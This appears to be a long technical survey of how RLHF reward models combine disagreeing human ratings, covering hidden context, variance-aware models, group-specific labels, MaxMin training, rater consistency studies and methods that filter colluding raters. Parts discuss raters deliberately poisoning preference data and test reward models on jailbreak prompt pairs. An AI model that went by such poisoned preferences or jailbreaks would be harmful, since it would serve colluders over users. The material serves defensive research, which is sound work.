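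Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Acceptability to most people is also a weaker standard than that of Community Notes, which requires support from people who usually disagree.

### Helpful and harmless labels in one model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context by training reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from the language model Llama 2 7B. With the original labels, the reward models could infer from the question whether responses had been judged on helpfulness or harmlessness, because most questions in the harmlessness half were meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the question no longer indicated which standard applied.

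They then took 187 pairs of ChatGPT and Claude answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the pooled model and 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels. But on ordinary questions, the harmlessness model did no better than chance, picking the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time, while the pooled model picked it 68.2% of the time.

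This is good evidence that mixing two standards can lead a reward model to favour harmful answers. It is weaker evidence about the chatbots of the time, because the relabelling created much of the conflict and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the resulting scores.

### Votes don't record how much people care

Suppose 55% of users gain 1 from answer A and 45% lose 10, while answer B is worth 0 to everyone. If all users vote for whichever answer is better for them, A wins 55% of comparisons. Its average value is

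$$0.55\times1-0.45\times10=-3.95$$

A Bradley–Terry model scores A about 0.2 points above B. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, training with a penalty strength of $\tau=0.1$ raises A's share to 88% and leaves the average user worse off.

More votes wouldn't help. If 55% of users gained 10 from A and 45% lost 1, the votes would be the same, but A's average value would be +5.05. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average value, even with unlimited data.

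Asking users how much each answer helps or hurts them would supply the missing information. But averaging their replies assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be dangerous.

Votes carry some information about stakes if people choose less consistently when they care less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. A user who gains 1 from A would choose it 73% of the time, and a user who loses 10 would almost never choose it. A would get only 40% of the votes, and B would rightly win. The paper proves that this assumption limits how far Borda's winner can fall short of the best average value, and that there is no limit without it. But the guarantee weakens as users vote more consistently, and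 someone with a mild preference for short answers may still choose them every time.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examined why raters disagreed. Its researchers read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and assigned each pair one or more causes. The table shows the causes that reached 10% in at least one dataset.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
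|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear question | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The large shares for length and formatting support this conclusion, but the researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters, and a lapse of attention isn't visible in the text the way a difference in length is. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so some of these splits would probably occur even among people with identical tastes.

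An ordinary reward model's scores don't show which pairs of answers raters disagree on. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether the gap between two answers' scores was smaller when raters were split. With a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels, a contested pair had a smaller gap than an uncontested one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label gave 44%.

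### Predicting a spread as well as a score

A reward model can instead predict how much raters' opinions of an answer vary. In the usual version, their scores for an answer follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer can then rank answers cautiously, by a low percentile of the scores instead of the mean, so that an answer some people consider terrible loses out.

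Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on their relabelled data, ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. The harmful answer scored higher in 20.3% of jailbreak pairs, down from 25.1% with the ordinary pooled model. A version that predicted probabilities for ten score levels instead of a bell curve lowered the share to 13.4%. Both versions lost about two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. When answers were ranked by their mean score, the shares were 30.5% and 32.1%, worse than with the ordinary model.

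A bell curve doesn't fit every kind of disagreement. Because it is symmetric, an answer that wins 55% of comparisons must have the higher mean, whatever its spread. In the example above, the model would therefore still put A's mean above B's, although cautious ranking could reverse the order. If all raters share a bias toward long answers, that bias creates no disagreement between them, so it doesn't widen the spread and cautious ranking doesn't correct it.

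Comparisons also don't determine the size of the spread. If 69% of raters prefer A to B, the means could be 0.5 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 5 apart with a combined spread of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this with two absolute judgments, or anchors: whether an answer clears a low bar $t_1$, and whether it clears a high bar $t_2$. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of raters say that it does, then

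$$s=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=t_1+s\,z_1,\qquad z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$$

In this example, the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1. If 69% of raters say an answer clears the low bar and 31% say it clears the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is 1. If the shares for a second answer are 98% and 2%, its mean is still 0.5, but its spread is only about 0.24 because raters largely agree that it is middling.

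In their experiments, however, Fang and colleagues set the bars at fixed percentiles of quality scores from another reward model or an AI judge, rather than asking people whether answers cleared them. The resulting spread therefore partly reflects the AI scorer, not just human disagreement.

They trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. Without anchors, the bell-curve model did about as well as Bradley–Terry. When trained on HelpSteer3, for example, it scored 78.7% on the RewardBench test, against 79.4% for Bradley–Terry. Adding anchors from the AI model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its score to 83.8%. When trained on MultiPref with the same kind of anchors, it scored 80.4%, against 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored MultiPref model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

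The Bradley–Terry models were not trained on the AI scorer's judgments, so some of the gain may come from extra information about quality rather than a better estimate of the spread. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same judgments would help separate these two effects.

Graded human votes can partly replace anchors. The bell-curve model in *Diverging Preferences* treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These fixed cutoffs set the scale, because doubling every mean and spread would make the model predict too many strong preferences. The model predicted votes as accurately as Bradley–Terry. It ranked contested pairs as more divisive than other pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but too low to identify contested pairs reliably.

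### A correct label for each group

A spread shows that people disagree, but not who is on which side. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes a separate correct label for each group of raters. It adapts Hovy and colleagues' spamming model so that a rater who isn't spamming reports their group's true label, and a rater's competence is the chance that they aren't spamming. The developer assigns raters to groups, usually from demographic questionnaires, and the model infers the labels and competences together.

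In a simulation with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, Ivey and colleagues compared NUTMEG with models that assume each item has one correct label, including Dawid–Skene. As the two groups' views diverged, the single-label models got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for Hovy's model, which is more likely to underestimate good raters.

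The simulation suited NUTMEG because all honest members of a group held the same view, whereas real groups are less uniform. Ivey and colleagues also trained classifiers on a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings and tested how well the classifiers predicted the spread of labels within each demographic group. Using NUTMEG's labels improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because views of what is offensive didn't divide along demographic lines. Xu and Jurgens likewise report that modelling demographics may bring only limited gains.

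NUTMEG needs many labels per item to be accurate for small groups. In another simulation, it reached 92% accuracy with five labels per item for a group that made up 30% of raters. For a group that made up 10%, it would have needed more than 15. If five raters are chosen at random, about 59% of items have no rater from a group that small. Most preference datasets have far fewer labels per item than this.

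NUTMEG also can't distinguish a group's values from a mistake its members share, since it would treat either as the group's "truth". Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers without demographic data could infer groups from raters' behaviour. Colluders who always vote alike could then be classed as their own group and get high competence scores.

### Training for the worst-off group

Even with a separate reward model for each group, a developer who trains only one language model still has to decide whom it should please. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the group that is worst off. They start with several reward models and use a form of EM to sort the raters. Each rater joins the reward model that best predicts their choices, each reward model is then retrained on its own raters, and the two steps repeat. The language model's objective is

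$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward. In each round, training improves the answers for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward.

In the 55/45 example, B scores higher under this objective because A leaves one group at −10 while B leaves both at 0. B would still score higher if 55% of users gained 10 from A and 45% lost only 1, even though A would then produce an average gain of 5.05. *MPO* (2025) shows that the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to make the total as low as possible. A group of 1% can therefore receive all the weight, and if its members are colluding, training will concentrate on satisfying them.

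Votes alone are also not enough to identify the worst-off group, because they determine only the differences between scores within each group. To compare groups, the developer has to choose a common zero and scale for their scores, and that choice can determine which group the training helps.

To test the method, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. Accuracy for the second group fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42.0%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large.

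They then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's by each group's standards. The model trained on ten-to-one pooled data won 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. MaxMin won 57.5% and 60.0%, but it learned its rewards from equal numbers of raters in each group. A pooled model trained on equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0%, so balancing the raters accounts for nearly half of the minority's improvement. The test also used only 50 questions, and the simulated raters sorted perfectly into two groups, which real people rarely do.

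### Several acceptable answers

*Hidden Consensus* argues that a question can have several acceptable answers, and that training toward a single winner discards the others. Its example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The paper makes the same objection to MaxMin and to personalised models, which may represent many kinds of people but still choose one answer per question.

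In the study, 20 Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 questions about contested local topics. Three people saw each question with three answers and could accept any number of them. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. The third answer in each set was the top choice on only 14 questions, but a majority accepted it on 73.

The 79% figure can't show that the accepted answers reflect different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On whether to use Malay in a private company, for instance, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national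 identity and business norms.

The argument doesn't depend on the 79% figure. If raters must choose between two answers, the data will mark one as worse even when both were fine. A reward model can give two such answers nearly equal scores, but strong training can turn a small gap into near-certainty, as it did when A's share rose to 88%. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable avoids forcing a choice, and would also give Fang and colleagues' method human judgments to use as anchors.

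### The case for one pooled reward

A pooled reward needs only one label per pair and no personal information about raters. NUTMEG and MaxMin require records of who judged what and enough judgments from each person or group. With the data most developers have, estimates for small groups could easily be worse than the pooled estimate they replace.

Pooling also works well when raters want the same thing. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling ranks answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, as ordinary carelessness might. It fails in the 55/45 example because people's reactions vary widely for A but not at all for B.

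When raters disagree because a question is unclear, an assistant can ask what the user meant, which doesn't require separate reward models. But developers would need to check that their evaluations don't discourage this. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge scored answers that asked for clarification 6.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several interpretations.

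Some questions have right answers, such as what dose of a medicine is safe. If a minority of raters shared a dangerous misconception about the dose, the majority would outvote them under a pooled reward. NUTMEG would instead record the misconception as their group's truth, and MaxMin could train the model to satisfy that group. Treating groups separately is safer when a developer has some way to tell whether a disagreement comes from values or from error.

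## PRISM and PluriHarms: telling error from real difference

One way to separate error from a difference in values is to ask the same person the same question again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered a political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same pattern in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings. They argue that developers should check whether a rating reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others.

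### The two datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered some conversations toward personal values or controversy. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without being told what counted as a good answer. The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers to each later message.

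PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise to each person's ratings and that scores are hard to compare between people. They still found differences between people who asked nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?" In their American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of beating three other models chosen at random.

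*PluriHarms* is smaller and more controlled than PRISM. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They used a language model to rewrite each of 5,692 original requests at 11 levels of harm, then took 64% of the final set from the middle three levels, where they expected people to disagree. As a result, PluriHarms has far more borderline cases than ordinary safety data.

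Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms is predictable. GPT-4.1's predictions for 50 of a person's ratings were off by about 20 points on average when it was given that person's other 100 ratings, and by about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Each rater is therefore consistent in some way, but this could reflect a habit of using the top of the scale as easily as a moral view. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact.

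### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds, each with its own check and remedy.

| Kind of response | Example | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | A score for a routine greeting | Repeat the identical question later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed on the spot | A score for a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model, which can seem balanced or evasive | Ask the same thing in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
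| Measurement artefact | A high score for an answer that only repeats the question | Change the order of the answers, and look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Real preference | A settled view on whether an AI should take political sides | The rating passes the other checks and fits the person's views on related questions | Train on it |

The categories overlap because someone with no attitude and someone with a very unstable one can produce identical ratings, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The checks also miss raters who interpret the task differently but consistently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every check. Interviews with raters and statistical comparisons between groups can uncover such differences.

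### Evidence from repeated and similar ratings

Kirk and colleagues didn't plan any repeats in PRISM, so Ghafouri and colleagues relied on participants who happened to produce the same exchange more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored near-identical content at least 15 points apart. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, and an appendix gives an overall rate of 54.9% for a pool of 43,933 pairs. These higher figures probably measure something else. The widest pool in the appendix has 60,557 pairs, and PRISM contains roughly 61,000 pairs of *different* answers to the same message, judging by its published totals. If these are the same pairs, most of the apparent inconsistency is people preferring one answer to another.

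The strictest test used only cases with the same message, answer and model. This left 44 inconsistent pairs, with an average gap of 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the pairs to raters having no real attitude, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot and four to measurement artefacts. They classed the remaining pair as a real but unsettled view.

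Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by hand, partly according to whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in the "no real attitude" group. Some of the gaps may also reflect how participants used the slider. A greeting that opened a conversation appeared beside up to three rival answers, and a participant may have scored it relative to them. They don't say how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the rate of inconsistency can't be calculated from the 44 cases.

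PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests and counted 240 inconsistencies in 673 comparisons. But in four of the pairs, they judged one request more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 cases, the rater had given the request they judged more harmful a clearly higher score, as expected.

Each of the remaining three pairs was the same request in different words, and a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But raters scored the first wording 15 points higher on average, so they may have seen a real difference. There is clearer evidence of error in another pair, two questions about finding security flaws in an app. Their average scores were 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more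 than 30 points apart.

### Where the 18.6% comes from

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Neither figure is based on repeated questions or the seven similar pairs.

They come from a different measure. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme in which that person had rated at least five requests, they calculated

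$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. Most raters averaged below 1, which suggests their ratings had at least some structure.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters at the median ratio. The less consistent half gave scores 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

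To get majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11 (7.3%). The paper doesn't explain its headline figure of 18.6%, but it may be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. It also gives no comparison with randomly chosen halves of the crowd, which would reverse some verdicts too, especially with so many borderline requests.

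Less consistent raters were more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. The direction of this difference matters more than the exact count, because careless errors cancel out in a large enough crowd only if they are as likely to be too high as too low. If these raters' permissiveness comes from carelessness, adding more of them won't correct it, and a safety filter trained on the labels will let through too many harmful requests.

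But the ratio may penalize careful raters. Suppose a dataset has five requests about office work and five about weapons, ranging from a question about a museum exhibit to one about building a bomb. One rater gives every office request 10 and every weapons request 90. Another also gives every office request 10, but scores the weapons requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous they are.

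On weapons, the first rater has a ratio of 0. The second has a ratio just above 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues would read as a sign of a weak or missing preference. The second rater is also more permissive, with an average score of 30 instead of 50. Neither rater was careless, yet the example reproduces the pattern in PluriHarms. This explanation is plausible because Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at every level of harm in the dataset. A developer who filtered by this ratio could dismiss raters who read the details and keep those who react to the topic.

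Asking both raters the same weapons questions a week later would help distinguish error from a real difference, since a careful rater would give roughly the same five scores again. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, so developers can't screen for it in advance.

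### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* which kinds of disagreement a developer can distinguish and what data this requires. Suppose raters' anonymous votes split evenly between answers A and B. Three very different crowds could have produced this result.

| Crowd | Votes for A | Raters who contradict themselves when asked again | Raters who choose "no preference" if allowed |
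|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans toward A or B at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If raters' leanings are random, the developer should collect more votes or treat the answers as equally good. If raters fall into fixed camps, the developer should use a method that models different values. If raters are indifferent, the developer should probably ask a better question or leave the pair out.

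For the general result, let $m$ be the chance that a rater prefers A minus the chance that they prefer B, so $m$ runs from −1 to 1. Let $\mu$ be the average of $m$ across raters, $\tau$ its variance across raters, and $\alpha$ the expected share of "no preference" responses. The variance $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement, because it is zero when all raters have the same tendencies, even if individual raters waver.

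If indifferent raters pick at random, the share of votes for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. The votes therefore determine $\mu$, but they are compatible with any values of $\alpha$ and $\tau$, neither of them negative, that satisfy

$$\alpha+|\mu|\le 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha+\tau+\mu^2\le 1$$

If 70% of votes go to A, for example, $\mu$ is 0.4. Lasting disagreement could be from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of responses could come from people with no preference. More anonymous votes would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not narrow either range.

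### Asking the same rater twice

Two raters can disagree because they have different tendencies or because one of them wavers. When one person contradicts an earlier answer, only wavering can be responsible. The difference between these two rates of disagreement therefore isolates the lasting part. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{different raters}}-D_{\text{same rater}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

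Suppose half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Overall, A gets 50% of the votes, so two randomly chosen raters disagree 50% of the time. A rater who answers twice gives conflicting answers $2\times0.9\times0.1=18\%$ of the time. The gap is 32 percentage points, and $\tau$ is twice that, or 0.64. The definition gives the same result, since $m$ is 0.8 for half the raters and −0.8 for the rest, so its variance is 0.64. If every rater chose A half the time, both rates would be 50% and $\tau$ would be zero.

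Estimating $\tau$ for a single pair of answers takes more raters than preference datasets have per pair. But because the rule is a subtraction, it also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer with two or three raters per pair and some repeat ratings could estimate how much of the disagreement about, say, medical questions is lasting.

The rule assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, apart from the rater's stable tendencies. This assumption fails if raters remember their first answer. Suppose all raters choose at random, except that half remember their first choice and repeat it. Only 25% of raters then contradict themselves, and the rule gives $\tau=0.5$ when the true value is zero. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and preferably asking the repeat in a different session.

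They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, which is inexpensive. In their example, 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Adding reworded questions and other checks raises the overhead to an estimated 15–25%, and a full retest with interviews adds at least 50%.

Repeats are more useful for measuring noise in a whole dataset than for assessing individual raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15–20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency. But someone who chooses at random will match their earlier answer 50% of the time, while someone who prefers one answer in each pair 75% of the time will match it 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2+0.25^2$). Over 20 repeats, the first person would average 10 matches and the second 12 or 13, and chance commonly moves either count by two or more. A developer who dismissed people based on these counts would lose many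 raters with weak but real preferences.

### Allowing "no preference"

A "no preference" button measures $\alpha$ directly, which repeated comparisons can't do. In the table above, random leanings and universal indifference produce the same rate of self-contradiction, so only the button can distinguish them. RGPO lost this kind of information by discarding ties.

The button also helps when indifferent raters don't pick at random. Suppose 60% of raters have no preference and the other 40% are evenly split between a long answer and a short one. If the indifferent raters choose the long answer 75% of the time when forced to pick, it gets 65% of the votes ($0.6\times0.75+0.4\times0.5$). A reward model would learn that people prefer the long answer, even though the raters with a preference are evenly split. Saravanan and colleagues show that when we don't know how the indifferent raters lean,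 forced votes no longer determine even $\mu$.

A rater who chooses "no preference" may find the answers equally good, be unable to compare them, or refuse to judge them. Separate buttons would distinguish these cases, but raters could still click "no preference" to finish faster.

All of Saravanan and colleagues' experiments are synthetic. They simulated comparisons that needed more votes, separate preferences or a better question, and gave all three types the same pattern of anonymous votes. A rule that used only those votes did little better than guessing, while a rule that also used repeats and "no preference" responses reliably chose the right action. This confirms that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. It is still unknown whether real raters meet those assumptions, particularly the one about memory.

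### Consistent raters can be biased or hostile

In the Dawid–Skene example, three of the five raters always pick the longer answer, and the other two judge correctness with 90% accuracy. When the developer repeats a question, the length raters always give the same answer, while the correctness raters do so only 82% of the time if their errors are independent between attempts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving more weight in training to more consistent raters, which would favour the three who ignore correctness.

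Repeating the question with the answers' positions swapped would expose a bias toward one side of the screen, but not this bias toward length.

Repeats are no better at catching raters with a fixed hostile aim. Suppose a company pays one rater to reject every answer that criticises it, and another rater rejects the same answers out of sincere conviction. Both will vote the same way each time, as will a script that runs a dozen accounts. The rule counts all of them as lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues state that $\tau$ may reflect values or something irrelevant but stable, such as a different reading of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating.

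A bias that every rater shares is even harder to detect. If everyone always prefers the flattering answer, both rates of disagreement are zero and nobody clicks "no preference", as would also happen if the flattering answer were better.

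## Filtering a hostile majority with a few trusted checks

Methods that use only votes fail when most raters work against the developer. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) simulated four raters who compared randomly generated stand-ins for a robot's movements. Their method learns one reward function for everyone and a trust value for each rater, which can be negative, like the competences in BoRaEM. When three raters were reliable and one tended to prefer the worse option, the learned reward pointed the right way in all 200 runs, but with those numbers reversed, it pointed the wrong way in all 200.

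Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a developer can overcome such a majority with a small amount of trusted information. The person running the project, called the manager, personally rates a few randomly chosen items.

### What the theorem promises

In their setting, $n$ raters judge $m$ items, with at least as many items as raters. Each item has a true quality between 0 and 1, and the manager wants to find the best fraction $\beta$ of them. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning they rank items roughly as the manager would and make independent errors. The manager doesn't know which raters are reliable, and they may be a minority. The other raters can collude, study how reliable raters behave, or rate some items honestly to gain credibility.

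The theorem gives the number of ratings needed from each rater, $k$, and from the manager, $k_0$:

$$k=O\!\left(\frac{\log^3(2/\delta)}{\beta\,\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\cdot\frac{m}{n}\right),\qquad k_0=O\!\left(\frac{\log(2/\alpha\beta\epsilon\delta)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss of quality, $\delta$ is the chance the method fails, and $O$ omits a constant factor. If the reliable raters match the manager on average, the chosen items are at most $3\epsilon$ worse on average than the best possible selection.

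To apply this to preference data, we can treat each pair of answers as an item with quality 1 if the first answer is better and 0 otherwise. If the answers are in random order, $\beta$ is about 0.5. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only orders of magnitude.

| Reliable share $\alpha$ | Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Ratings per pair | Manager's checks | Ratings per pair at the hoped-for rate |
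|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 2,400 | 50 | 63 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 20,000 | 50 | 125 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 310,000 | 200 | 500 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 2,500,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The manager's work is feasible and doesn't grow with the number of raters or items. The raters' work is far more than is practical, since preference datasets usually have one to five ratings per pair. Steinhardt and colleagues said their figure for raters was probably higher than necessary, and hoped a better analysis might reduce it to about $1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon^2)$, the formula used for the last column. The algorithm might also do well with fewer ratings than the proof requires, but they didn't test it on real raters.

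If reliable raters are noisy and match the manager's yes-or-no verdict only 60% of the time, the guaranteed loss rises from $3\epsilon$ to $11\epsilon$. Restoring the original guarantee takes about 180 times as many ratings and 13 times as many checks.

### Why the manager has to check anything

If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, colluders can copy the reliable raters' behaviour but apply it to a shuffled list of items. For example, a colluder might rate item 57 the way a reliable rater would rate item 12. The two groups then have the same size, internal agreement and error rates, so the ratings alone cannot show which group is reliable.

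However, the colluders can create only limited confusion. If 40% of raters are reliable, there is room for at most two separate groups of that size. In general, if a fraction $\alpha$ of raters are reliable, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ such groups, so the manager has to choose from a short list.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extended this idea to many other statistical problems. They call it "list-decodable learning" to produce such a list and "semi-verified learning" to choose from it using a little verified data. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes roughly $\log m$ verified points. If two candidate sets of labels differ on half the pairs, the false one has about a 0.1% chance of matching all of ten random checks. If the two sets differ on only 5% of pairs, the manager needs about 60 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference.

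Checks can pick the best candidate but can't improve it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced low-accuracy lists, so the final answer was poor too.

### How the algorithm works

The software first assigns items to raters at random, so colluders can't choose what they rate. The manager rates a random sample of those items only after all the ratings are in. Colluders might recognise gold questions and answer those honestly, but here there are no special questions to recognise, and they have already submitted their ratings when the manager checks the sample.

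The ratings form a table $\tilde A$ with a row for each rater, a column for each item and zeros where a rating is missing. The algorithm uses it to build a complete table $M$ that marks each rater's estimated favourites:

$$\max_M \sum_{i,j}\tilde A_{ij}M_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le M_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\le\beta m,\quad \|M\|_*\le\frac{2}{\alpha\epsilon}\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}$$

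The sum is larger when the marked items are ones the rater scored highly. The limit on each row caps every rater at the same number of favourites. Without it, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

The last limit fills in the gaps in the table. Because the reliable raters roughly agree, their rows in an ideal table would all be the same. Such a block has rank 1, because a single pattern generates every row. The nuclear norm $\|M\|_*$ is a substitute for rank that is easier to optimise, and keeping it small makes the algorithm fit the ratings with a few patterns shared by many raters. Two raters with no items in common can still end up with the same pattern, through other raters whose items overlap with both of theirs.

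A block of identical rows for the reliable raters has a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}$. The limit is $1/\alpha$ times larger, so that it can accommodate rival groups' patterns as well as the honest one. The limit also includes a factor of $2/\epsilon$, which Steinhardt and colleagues aren't sure is necessary. Hostile raters can affect a reliable rater's row only through this shared limit, and the hardest part of the proof shows that the effect is small.

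The algorithm then picks a small number of rows at random, 27 if $\alpha=0.4$ and $\delta=0.01$, so that at least one is very likely to be good. It scores each row against the manager's ratings, keeps the highest-scoring one, and rounds it to a list of chosen items. That row might belong to a colluder, but this does no harm if it marks the right items.

The guarantee covers average quality, not the accuracy of each item. If colluders lie about only five pairs out of 10,000, a manager who makes 50 random checks has about a 2.5% chance of checking any of them. The final labels could be wrong on all five and still easily satisfy the theorem. Like BoRaEM, the method therefore offers little protection against people who want to change only a few answers.

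### Finding colluders from agreement rates

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, try to detect colluding raters directly. They assume that honest raters err independently, as in the Dawid–Skene model. If there are two equally common labels and each rater is equally accurate on both, raters with accuracies $p$ and $q$ should agree on a share $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$ of items. Two honest raters who are each right 70% of the time should therefore agree on 58% of items. Two colluders with the same accuracy who copy each other agree on 100%, and this excess agreement reveals the collusion.

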